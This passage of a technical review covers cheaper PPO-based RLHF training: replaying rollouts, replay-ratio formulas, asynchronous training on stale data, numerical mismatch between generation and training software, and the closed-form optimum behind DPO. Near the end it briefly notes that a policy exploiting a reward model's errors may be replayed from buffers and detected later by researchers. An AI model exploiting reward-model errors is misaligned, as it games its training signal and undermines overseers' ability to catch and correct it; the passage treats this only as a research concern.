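| Online shopping | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.88 | 1.81 |
| Search questions | 2.24 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 1.64 |

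The rule avoided the collapse in every setting and slightly improved final performance. The largest reduction in rollouts was 2.93-fold, but it reduced time only 1.37-fold, because reuse cuts generation but adds training passes.

Those two numbers also put an upper limit on the share of time spent on generation. If each batch went through at most four training passes of equal length, the work done once per batch, including generation, took no more than about 62% of an ordinary iteration in that run. The paper cites a generation share of over 80% as its motivation. If generation had taken 80% of the time in this run, the same reduction in rollouts would have made training at least 1.8 times as fast.

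None of these runs used PPO with a learned reward model, and the paper leaves standard PPO to future work. Rare tokens can have inflated ratios in either setting. GRPO may be more vulnerable because it has no value model to assign credit to individual tokens, but extra passes can also overfit PPO's value model.

### The same number of uses, spread over several batches

*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, October 2026) separates how many times a sample is used from how those uses are arranged. The experiments trained simulated robots to reach, hop, walk and run. The replay variants trained the policy on the two, four or eight most recent batches together. Each old sample kept the advantage calculated when it was collected.

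Even ordinary PPO reuses data heavily in this field. On the hopping task, it made 10 passes over each batch of 2,048 samples in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates. Montenegro's team compared this with PPO making 40 passes over the newest batch, or 1,280 updates. They also trained a variant that made 10 passes over the last four batches combined. This variant also made 1,280 updates per round, and it used each sample 40 times because samples stayed for four rounds. It therefore matched 40-pass PPO in number of updates, uses per sample, and amount of new data collected.

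The results below are average final scores over ten runs, where higher is better. The version in the last column replayed four batches but used larger minibatches, so it made no more updates than ordinary PPO.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Four times the passes | Four batches, four times the updates | Four batches, same updates as PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.25 | −4.17 |
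| Walker | 2,430 | 682 | 3,740 | 2,820 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 3,220 | 2,810 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,960 | 5,760 |

Making four times as many passes over one batch badly damaged three of the four policies. Replaying four batches produced a higher average score than ordinary PPO on every task, even though the replayed data was older. Replay also improved scores when the number of updates stayed the same, so the gains came at least partly from the additional data.

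The comparison is imperfect because PPO's extra passes also trained the value model repeatedly on one batch, while the replay variants trained it only on the newest data and used old samples only for the policy. Some of the collapse may therefore have come from an overfitted value model.

Longer replay windows helped less. With eight batches and eight times as many updates, the hopping robot scored 2,130, below ordinary PPO. Only 8 of the 64 samples in each minibatch were fresh, and the policy was updated 2,560 times per round. Montenegro and colleagues suspect that these factors, together with outdated advantages, caused the decline. When they used only as many updates as PPO, the robot still scored 2,750 with eight batches. Replay mostly improved final performance, and it consistently sped up learning on only two tasks.

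They also tried weighting old samples with the balance heuristic, which replaces the denominator of the importance ratio with the action's average probability under all the policies in the window. Suppose an old policy gave an action a probability of 0.1, and the newest one gives it 0.4. The ordinary ratio for the old sample is 4. With only these two policies in the window, the average is 0.25 and the ratio is 1.6. The heuristic keeps more old data within the clipping band, but it can also move fresh samples outside it before the first update. Neither weighting was better on every task. For a large language model, the balance heuristic would also require keeping several versions of the policy and scoring every stored response with them.

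These experiments used PPO with a value model, unlike most recent work on reuse. However, the policies were small networks controlling simulated robots, so the results are not enough to recommend a window of four batches for RLHF.

### The best replay ratio

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives the clearest analysis of how much replay is worthwhile for language models. It weighs the compute needed to generate a rollout against two drawbacks of reusing one: the rollout becomes stale, and it provides less new information each time.

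In this setup, the program generates $R$ new rollouts at each step and adds them to a buffer that holds the latest $N$. It then draws $B$ rollouts at random for an update and leaves them in the buffer. A rollout stays there for $N/R$ steps and is drawn an average of $B/N$ times per step, so the program uses it $B/R$ times on average. This average is the replay ratio, the number of samples trained on for each sample generated.

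*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog post that works through the derivation, gives the noise in an update as

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac1B+\frac1N+\frac{\rho}{R}\right).$$

Here $x=N/R$ is the number of steps for which a rollout stays in the buffer, and $\bar\sigma^2(x)$ is the average noise of one sample, which grows as the buffer holds older data. The number $\rho$ measures how strongly the errors of different samples in the buffer are correlated. They are correlated because earlier samples have already influenced the policy that later trains on the buffer. (In this formula, $\rho$ is not an importance ratio.)

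An update costs $B+\mu R$, where $\mu$ is the cost of generating a rollout divided by the cost of training on one. With a fixed budget, cheaper updates allow more of them, and more updates average out more noise. The best design therefore minimises cost times noise. Writing $y=B/R$ for the replay ratio, that product is

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\,(y+\mu)\left(\frac1y+\frac1x+\rho\right).$$

For a given $x$, only two terms depend on $y$ once the brackets are multiplied out: $\mu/y$, which falls with reuse because the program generates less, and $y(\rho+1/x)$, which rises because additional samples repeat what earlier ones taught. The sum is lowest at

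$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}.$$

Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and rollouts stay in the buffer for 10 steps, so the denominator is 0.2. If generating a rollout takes four times as much compute as training on it, then $\mu=4$ and the best ratio is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If generating takes only a quarter as much, then $\mu=0.25$ and the best ratio is $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.1. The values of $\rho$ and $x$ are illustrative, but the best ratio depends strongly on how much compute generation takes relative to training.

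| Generation cost relative to training, $\mu$ | Generation's share of cost at one use | Best replay ratio | Saving over a ratio of 1, same buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 6.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 4.5 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 1.8 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.1 | Less than 1% |

The number of worthwhile uses per rollout also depends on whether the aim is to save time or computation. A PPO system that spends 80% of its time generating and scoring rollouts has a $\mu$ of 4 when measured in time. If its four models are equal in size, generating and scoring take 40% of the computation, which gives a $\mu$ of 0.67. The same system could then justify four or five uses per rollout to save time, but fewer than two to save computation.

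The first additional use of a rollout reduces the total cost the most. At $\mu=4$, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the total cost by 30%, and raising it to the optimum of 4.5 lowers it by 40%. The exact ratio matters little near the optimum, since the total cost at a ratio of 8 is only 9% above the minimum. The best ratio grows with the square root of the generation cost, so that cost has to quadruple before the best ratio doubles.

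A larger buffer size $x$ makes repeated samples less similar, which favours more reuse, but the data is older and noisier. If the standard deviation of the noise grows as $x^{0.12}$, the best buffer holds about 10 steps of data at $\mu=4$ and about two at $\mu=0.25$. A smaller buffer and less reuse are therefore both better when generation takes little compute. Even if old data never became noisier, the correlation between samples would limit the best ratio to $\sqrt{\mu/\rho}$, or 6.3 in the first example.

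The formula is more useful for showing these relationships than for choosing a setting. A team would have to measure $\rho$ and how the noise grows for its own task, and the optimum assumes a very long run with a learning rate close to zero. With larger steps, the policy changes more between updates, and the bias from old rollouts matters more.

*RL Experience Replay* reports that replay saved up to 40% of compute without losing accuracy in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. One good configuration assigned five workers to generation and three to training, while the system without replay used six and two. If the original split kept all the workers busy, the new one generated five-sixths as many rollouts and trained on 1.5 times as many. Each rollout would then have been used in only about 1.8 updates on average.

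The policy learned slightly less from each update, but each update took less compute. Larger buffers made learning even slower but more stable. Replay also improved the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct more than it improved the accuracy of a single attempt. *RL Experience Replay* attributes this to older responses keeping the policy from settling on one line of reasoning. These results come from training with verifiable rewards, where a correct answer remains correct. With a learned reward model, a buffer could keep replaying responses that had exploited the reward model's errors.

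### Replay in larger training systems

Replay is still unusual for language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for them as almost entirely on-policy. One reason is that simple replay often makes training worse. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts. The model learned more slowly and performed worse at the end.

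Their own system, ReFlow, uses replay more cautiously. It generates rollouts and trains the policy at the same time on separate GPUs, and fills gaps in a training batch with rollouts it has already used. Replayed rollouts can make up at most half of a batch and must come from the latest version of the policy or the one before it. When half the batch is replayed, the system trains on two rollouts for every one it generates.

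ReFlow also gives each replayed rollout half the weight of a new one. If half the batch is replayed, old data then contributes a third of the gradient. The reason for using a lower weight is that mixing in some old data reduces noise, while its bias does damage in proportion to the square of its weight. Suppose the gradients from new and replayed data are equally noisy, with a variance of 1, and the replayed gradient has a squared bias of 2. Giving replayed data a weight of $a$ produces an expected squared error of

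$$(1-a)^2+a^2(1+2).$$

The error is 1 without replay. It stays at 1 when old and new data are weighted equally, but falls to 0.75 when the old data gets a weight of one quarter. This calculation assumes that the errors in the old and new data are unrelated. Reuse weakens that assumption, because the old data has already shaped the policy that generated the new data.

On mathematics and coding tasks, with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, ReFlow processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as competing systems and reached comparable final rewards. Tokens per second is a measure that favours replay, because it counts a rollout's tokens again each time the rollout is reused for training. The curves of reward against time are better evidence, and they show ReFlow reaching similar rewards sooner.

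Tian and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came from replay alone. ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as the workload changes, and better scheduling of requests increased generation speed by 10% in one test. Replay probably helped keep the training GPUs busy. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they were idle 16% of the time, compared with 56% in another asynchronous system. Tian and colleagues also describe an earlier replay method, RePO, which sometimes outperformed GRPO, but its extra updates made training take about 15% longer.

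Other methods replay only selected responses. *RLEP* (2025) collects correct answers from an earlier training run and adds some of them to each new group of responses. This can help GRPO with difficult problems, where all the new answers may be wrong and receive the same reward, making every advantage zero. Adding a stored correct answer makes the advantages nonzero, so the policy can learn from the group. RLHF has no equivalent of a verified answer, and choosing responses by their reward-model scores would favour those that exploit the reward model.

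*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) selects old groups of responses partly by how far the policy has moved since generating them. In its tests, replaying data from one step earlier worked slightly worse than this selection, and replaying data from ten steps earlier made training collapse. *Prompt replay* (2026) avoids stale responses by storing only prompts. It reuses prompts that the policy answers correctly about half the time and generates new responses to them. This makes generation more useful, but every update still needs fresh rollouts.

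### A number of passes or an amount of change

In these results, the workable number of passes varies by setting. Training on Dota 2 worked best with about one use of each sample. Four passes eventually ruined GRPO training on reasoning tasks, but were workable in PPO-based RLHF on short Reddit summaries. Eight did no visible harm when PPO was used only to shorten responses, and policies for simulated robots are routinely trained with ten.

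The size of the policy change explains more, which is consistent with the analysis by Döring's team. Miao and colleagues got better results from their stopping rule than from any fixed number of updates between one and four. Raising the rule's maximum from four updates to six or eight changed little, which suggests that the gradient signal mattered more than the exact cap. In a student project on arithmetic puzzles, *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?*, Parthasarathy similarly found that heavier replay needed tighter clipping.

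Reuse is limited by the amount of evidence in a batch as well as by the distance between policies. Each pass over a batch makes the policy depend more on chance patterns in it. In the robot experiments, replaying four batches was much safer than making extra passes over one, even though it used older data. A large policy change may be justified with thousands of varied rollouts but reckless with a few hundred. This is also why $\rho$ limits reuse in the formula even when age does not.

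An average measure of how far the policy has moved can also miss a collapse. The KL divergence showed no clear sign of trouble when Miao's model collapsed, because a few rare tokens can dominate the gradient while most of the policy has barely moved. A useful stopping rule has to track the tokens with extreme ratios, or a quantity that responds to them, such as the output layer's gradient.

The direct evidence for PPO with a learned reward model is limited to a toy length task and ordinary practice on short responses. It supports a few passes when responses are short and the learning rate is low. Long responses give the policy more chances to drift and contain more rare tokens that can cause problems, so a number of passes that worked on summaries should be tested before it is used on long responses.

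## Training on rollouts from slightly older models

Asynchronous training saves time by having some GPUs generate new rollouts while others train on earlier ones, so neither group has to wait for the other. Unlike sample reuse, it does not reduce the number of rollouts the policy generates. The program can still train on each rollout just once, but by the time it does, the policy is one or more updates past the version that generated the rollout.

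### Overlapping generation and training

When generation and training run on separate GPUs, synchronous training leaves one group idle while the other works. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a comparison of 16 open-source training libraries, describes how such a system stalls while it waits for the longest response in a batch and again while it copies the new parameters to the generation software.

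An asynchronous program removes most of this waiting. The generation GPUs put a finished batch in a queue and immediately start the next one with whatever parameters they have. The training GPUs take the batch, score it and update the policy. The program then sends the new parameters to the generation GPUs, which use them for the next batch they start.

Suppose generating a batch takes 6 minutes, scoring it and training on it in a single update take another 4 minutes in total, and copying takes no time. The table shows when each stage runs, in minutes.

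| Batch | Synchronous: generation | Synchronous: training | Asynchronous: generation | Asynchronous: training | Staleness when asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–6 | 6–10 | 0–6 | 6–10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10–16 | 16–20 | 6–12 | 12–16 | 1 |
| 3 | 20–26 | 26–30 | 12–18 | 18–22 | 1 |
| 4 | 30–36 | 36–40 | 18–24 | 24–28 | 1 |

The synchronous program finishes a batch every 10 minutes and the asynchronous one every 6, which is 1.67 times as fast. Both do the same arithmetic and generate the same number of rollouts per update, but in the asynchronous program, every batch after the first comes from a model that is one update old.

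That figure would be higher with InstructGPT's eight minibatches per batch, where a one-batch delay would make a rollout 8 updates old at the first minibatch and 15 at the last. A reported lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured in batches or updates.

Overlap alone can at most double the speed, and only when the two stages take equally long. The gain also depends on which synchronous system is used for comparison. If all the GPUs generate and then all train, and doubling the number of GPUs halves the time, the stages in the example take 3 and 2 minutes. A batch then takes 5 minutes, which is less than in the asynchronous version. Real synchronous systems are slower than this because extra GPUs do not speed up the longest response, and switching between stages requires moving models in and out of memory.

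Longer queues keep the GPUs busier but make the data older. OpenRLHF sets the default queue size to 1 for this reason, according to its *Async Training & Partial Rollout* documentation. Like OPPO and APRIL, OpenRLHF can continue unfinished responses after a model update. The per-token importance ratios remain valid if the program records each token's probability under the model version that generated it.

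*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a response is being generated from the lag added while it waits in the queue. A long response might already be three updates old when it ends and then wait for two more. In the paper's method, PACE, the number of waiting rollouts determines how many are rejected, and their effective staleness determines which ones. On mathematics, PACE improved accuracy over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves, though the work of generating each rejected rollout is wasted.

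### Asynchronous RLHF

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) was the first study of this approach for RLHF. It began by measuring how much staleness harms performance, using a 410-million-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train the ordinary reward model, and the policy was evaluated by how often this larger model scored its summaries above human-written ones.

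To control staleness exactly, they generated $N$ minibatches of 512 responses and then made one update with each, so the last minibatch was $N-1$ updates old by the time it was used. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64. Every run made 256 updates on about 130,000 responses and used each response once, which separates the effect of staleness from that of reuse.

PPO's win rate was highest at $N=1$, almost as high at $N=2$, and then fell roughly with the logarithm of $N$. But when the researchers plotted win rate against the policy's drift from its starting point, all the runs lay on the same curve. Stale data slowed PPO's progress along the curve without increasing the drift at a given win rate. More updates might therefore recover the lost quality, but they would take up some of the time that asynchronous training saves.

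The team compared PPO with three alternatives: RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method with no value model; online DPO, which learns from the contrast between a better and a worse response; and best-of-2, which imitates the better of two responses. PPO did best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO got much worse as the data aged. Only online DPO still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. Best-of-2 also declined, so sampling two responses per prompt does not by itself explain online DPO's robustness. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast in online DPO's loss may be responsible.

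Larger policies were less affected by stale data. With online DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best result even at $N=64$, while the 410-million-parameter policy fell far short of its best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$. A larger reward model reduced drift but did not make training more robust to stale data.

They then ran online DPO asynchronously, one update behind, on four A100 GPUs. The asynchronous run matched synchronous training in win rate and drift, and at 2.8 billion parameters it was about 25% faster. Part of this gain came from generating text with vLLM, a program built for fast generation, while the synchronous run used a training library. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast as that library.

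A chatbot experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives a fairer comparison because the synchronous and asynchronous runs both used vLLM on one GPU and trained on seven. The asynchronous run took 38% less time, and each chatbot had a 57.2% win rate against human-written answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. On grade-school mathematics with an answer checker, asynchronous training cut the time from 218 minutes to 129. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as 68% faster, which is a 41% reduction in time, about the same as for the chatbot.

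Asynchronous training also left the generation GPU idle half the time at 2.8 billion parameters, because training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one. The team used the idle time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on only the best and the worst. This needed half as many updates and reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but the policy drifted further from its starting point. When generation was slower than training, making two or three updates with each minibatch raised the win rate for a given number of responses for the two smaller policies, but also increased drift.

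The fully asynchronous runs all used online DPO. For PPO, the study has only the controlled staleness experiment, which supports a lag of about one update. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that Tulu 3 used their one-step method. This is some evidence that the method works with PPO and a value model, though Tulu 3's PPO rewards came from an answer checker.

### Separating the correction from the clipping band

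AReaL, an asynchronous training system that Fu, Gao and colleagues described in 2025, changes PPO's objective so that it can use older rollouts. Ordinary PPO uses the behaviour policy both as the denominator of the importance ratio and as the centre of the clipping band.

Clipping relative to the policy that generated a rollout causes trouble once the rollout is several updates old. Suppose updates on other rollouts have since raised a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is already 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the token's gradient before the first update on this rollout. The gradients that remain outside the clipping range push the policy back toward the one that generated the rollout. This limits overshooting when the data is fresh, but with old data it works against improvements from earlier updates.

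AReaL's decoupled objective uses a different policy for each purpose:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, the proximal policy, is a recent version of the model. If the proximal policy gives the token a probability of 0.13, then $u_t$ starts at 1 and the fraction in front is 1.3. The token gets a full gradient, weighted by 1.3 to correct for the token's age, and clipping begins at a probability of 0.156 instead of 0.12. Inside the clipping band, the product of the two fractions is the ordinary importance ratio, so the change only affects where clipping begins.

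Computing the proximal policy's probabilities takes another forward pass, which adds about 10% to the computation in a PPO iteration with four models of equal size. The formula also sets no upper limit on the fraction in front, so a token whose probability has risen sharply since generation can still dominate an update.

With the decoupled objective, AReaL lost about a point of accuracy when rollouts were up to eight versions old. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* documentation gives an objective of the same form, and a newer version of the documentation describes the correction as "required for convergence".

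Ordinary PPO clipping does not always fail on old data. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and refreshed the model that generated the rollouts only once every 64 updates. Training with PPO's clipping rule did not collapse, although other corrections scored higher.

### How much staleness is too much

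Results from 2026 differ widely on how much lag training can tolerate. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics using plain GRPO with a fixed lag. Synchronous training was stable, but every stale run collapsed and never recovered, at around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16, and step 130 with a lag of 32. If the runs had stopped at step 200, a lag of 8 would have looked safe.

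Before each collapse, consecutive gradients began to point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed near 0 in synchronous training. With a lag of 8, it spiked at around step 180, about 40 steps before rewards fell, and with a lag of 16, it rose as early as step 80.

Delayed feedback can produce this pattern, since old rollouts do not reflect the policy's latest updates and training can repeat the same correction. In a simple model of this delay, each update subtracts a fraction $a$ of the error as it was $k$ updates ago. With no delay, the error shrinks for any $a$ between 0 and 2. With a delay of 8 updates, $a$ has to be below 0.18, and with a delay of 64, below 0.024. Above these limits, the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. Importance ratios correct part of the delay in real training, but the simple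 model suggests that a lower learning rate allows a longer lag.

Xu's method, GAC, adjusts each update according to the similarity between the new gradient and the previous one. When the similarity is moderately high, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the previous one and leaves the rest unchanged. When it is very high, GAC skips the update. Xu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and report stable training at large lags, with accuracy close to that of synchronous training. They consider the similarity a likely cause of the collapse as well as a warning sign. The method's success supports this, but shrinking and skipping updates also reduces how much the model changes overall, which would help against most kinds of instability.

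REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and Inferact, worked with a much longer lag. It weights each token by its importance ratio, without clipping or sample rejection, and runs generation and training with numerically identical code. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method trained stably for 20,000 updates, learned at a lag of 64, and completed 2.40 times as many training steps per hour as a synchronous version.

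These findings conflict less than they appear to. REINFORCE Zero ran at a lag of 64 on tool use and at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics. The only lag that both groups tried on mathematics was therefore 8, and there Xu's baseline clipped around the old policy while REINFORCE Zero did not clip. Shen's team attributes its stability to the matching code, arguing that importance weighting can handle the smooth changes due to lag but not erratic numerical differences. Numerical differences alone can't explain Xu's collapses, because the synchronous run was stable, but they may have made the stale runs worse.

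In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues trained stably on rollouts 128 updates old by choosing a baseline that minimises noise in the off-policy gradient. They found that clipping and masking extreme importance weights worked at low lags but were unreliable at high ones. The lag a run can tolerate therefore also depends on the correction it uses, so a fixed lag is a poor safety limit, as is a fixed number of passes.

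A low lag may also be enough to achieve most of the saving. On a long tool-use task, Huang's method reached the same accuracy as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast, with a lag of only two updates. Overlap alone can at most double the speed. This speed-up and REINFORCE Zero's 2.40 are both larger, so some of the gain must have another source, probably no longer waiting for the longest responses. Huang and colleagues describe asynchronous training as standard in most large runs, with typical speed-ups of two to three times.

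### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even synchronous training is slightly off-policy when the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same token. The difference comes from rounding. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 lands exactly halfway between them and rounds back to 2, so adding it twice still gives 2. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

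Each layer of a language model adds up long lists of numbers. The generation software processes a response one token at a time, while the training software processes the whole text at once, and the two often group these additions differently. Gholipour and colleagues note that the resulting gap is small for each token but builds up over long responses, and remains even at zero lag.

Yao, Liu and colleagues described the problem in 2025 using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and proposed capping the importance weights. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 between the two programs. Clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. With identical numerics, the run clipped no tokens and stayed stable. If 0.013 is an average per token, a typical token's probability differed by about 16% between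 the programs. That is roughly ten times the change estimated earlier for fairly fresh rollouts, so software differences can matter more than the age of the data.

Mismatches between generation and training don't always make training unstable. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model while generating its rollouts in 8-bit floating point, the policy gradient stayed stable for 800 steps without any correction. They argue that small mismatches cause damage slowly, which would explain why other groups disagree about how serious the problem is.

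### Why small errors accumulate

Marek and Ryabinin trace the damage to a part of the gradient they call drift. Suppose every response receives a reward of 1. The policy being trained gives one response a probability of $p=0.50$, but the generation software gives it $q=0.51$. With a single logit as the parameter, the average log-probability gradient over the generated samples is $q-p=0.01$. Training therefore makes that response slightly more likely, even though it earns no more reward than any other.

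If the generating model were fixed, this would stop as soon as $p$ reached 0.51. But the program copies the updated policy back to the generation software, which adds the same error again, so the target moves each time the policy is updated. This is why a tiny mismatch can ruin reinforcement learning, even though training on text from a very different model can be stable.

For a general reward $R$ and log-probability gradient $s$, the average update at a given point in the text is

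$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s).$$

The product on the right is drift, which depends only on the average reward and pulls the policy toward the generating model when that average is positive. The covariance contains the useful information about which tokens led to higher rewards. GRPO's group average does not remove drift, because it centres rewards over whole responses, and the expected advantage is still positive partway through a promising answer.

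Score centering makes the drift term zero by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ from each token's gradient. The two-response example, where the old probability is 0.5 and the current probability is 0.8, illustrates what remains after centering.

| Estimate from the old samples | Gradient |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.20 |
| Score centering | 0.25 |
| Importance weights capped at 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Capped weights and score centering | 0.14 |
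| True gradient | 0.16 |

Centering restores the correct sign, but the size is still wrong because the covariance is measured over the old policy's choices. Importance weights address the error in size, and centering removes the bias that the cap introduces.

The experiments follow the same pattern. When Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the generating model once every 64 updates, score centering worked best in combination with capped or masked importance weights. When the mismatch came from low-precision numbers, centering alone was enough. In the harshest test at 30 billion parameters, with 8-bit integers for generation and 4-bit integers for the stored intermediate results, centering reached 30% training accuracy. Capped weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. The team made these mismatches extreme so that differences would appear within a few hundred steps, and the gaps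 would probably be smaller in an ordinary run. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy.

### The cost of each remedy

The mismatch disappears when the training and generation software do identical arithmetic. Zhang, Chai and colleagues fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, kept running totals in 32-bit precision, and had the training software reuse the generation software's forward computation. They checked on 64 of Google's TPU chips that both programs produced the same probabilities down to the last bit.

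Marek and Ryabinin considered this impractical because of the engineering work and the loss of generation speed. Newer measurements weaken that objection. Shen, Hu and colleagues report that matching the two programs reduced generation throughput by 8.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that an AI agent can now do the engineering for each new model. If generation takes 70% of the time, an 8.7% loss makes an iteration about 7% longer. REINFORCE Zero's gain of 2.40 times is relative to a synchronous version that already used the slower matching code. If the 8.7% loss applied to the whole iteration, the gain over ordinary synchronous code would be about 2.2 times.

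In the researchers' own software, training with score centering took within 1% of the time needed for the other methods. Score centering needs more data from the generation stage, however. Storing the probability of every token in a 152,000-token vocabulary would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the policy in training. This worked as well as the full calculation, and storing only 32 tokens per position was also enough.

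Using identical numerics in generation and training is the cleaner solution for synchronous training, because it makes the data truly on-policy. In asynchronous training, the rollouts still come from an older model, so the program still needs importance weights. Score centering is more useful when a team wants to generate at low precision for speed, since identical numerics would require training at low precision too.

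### Staleness with a learned reward model

The results for AReaL, GAC, REINFORCE Zero, *Stable Asynchrony* and score centering all come from tasks with verifiable rewards. The numerical mismatch also occurs in PPO-based RLHF, because it arises before the response is scored, but short answers give it fewer tokens over which to build up. The value model may also reduce drift. Marek and Ryabinin point out that subtracting an accurate prediction of the reward at each token would cancel drift on average, which subtracting GRPO's group average cannot do. In asynchronous PPO, however, those predictions are likely to become more outdated as the lag grows.

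If the policy finds a way to exploit the reward model's errors, training on a long queue of old rollouts also delays the appearance of that behaviour in the data, which leaves researchers waiting longer to stop the run or retrain the reward model. Stale data did not worsen the trade-off between win rate and drift in Noukhovitch's PPO runs, which is partly reassuring. However, those runs used a small policy and short summaries, and PPO had already lost much of its performance at lags well below the 64 updates that REINFORCE Zero tolerated.

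## The case for replacing PPO

Reusing batches and overlapping generation with training both make PPO cheaper, but the policy still has to write new responses for as long as training lasts. Several groups have proposed methods that avoid this. The argument for them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. PPO learns only from responses that the current policy, or a recent version of it, has generated.
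2. Generating those responses takes much of the training time.
3. Stored responses can teach a policy the same behaviour.
4. A method that trains on stored responses therefore reaches the same result at lower cost.

Three papers from 2023 based the case for alternatives to PPO partly on sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) described its method as "eliminating the need for sampling from the LM during fine-tuning". In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) expected their method to be more efficient than online RLHF because "the training dataset is produced offline, which allows data reuse". *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) objected that "PPO can only learn from samples from its learned model". Open-source PPO software for language models was new and slow at the time.

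The limits on reuse and staleness support the claim about fresh responses, though Yuan's wording is too strong, since PPO tolerates data that is a few updates old. In most direct measurements of PPO, generation takes between half and four-fifths of the training time. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a model can learn the same behaviour from stored responses. It also assumes that somebody has already generated and judged those responses.

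### The optimal policy in closed form

PPO-based RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any prompt $x$, the policy that reaches the maximum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to 1. Solving it for the reward gives

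$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 2 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The factors are $e^2=7.39$ and $e^1=2.72$, so the optimal policy generates the better response 73% of the time.

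The useful consequence for stored data is that

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

has the same value, $\beta\log Z(x)$, for every response to a prompt. In the example it is $2-0.38$ for the better response and $1+0.62$ for the worse one, and both equal 1.62.

The condition above applies to each response separately, whereas a policy gradient depends on how often the policy produces each response. Checking the condition requires the response's reward and its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. It doesn't require knowing where the response came from or how often that source would produce it, so no importance ratio is needed.

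This supports the claim that stored data can teach the same behaviour, but with two qualifications. Training on a dataset tests the condition only on the responses it contains. If the network cannot satisfy the condition for all of them at once, it will fit the most frequent ones best, so the source of the data matters again. Offline training is certain to reach PPO's optimum only with complete data and a perfect fit.

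The remaining obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. Most methods that use the condition differ in how they handle this constant.

### How DPO removes the constant
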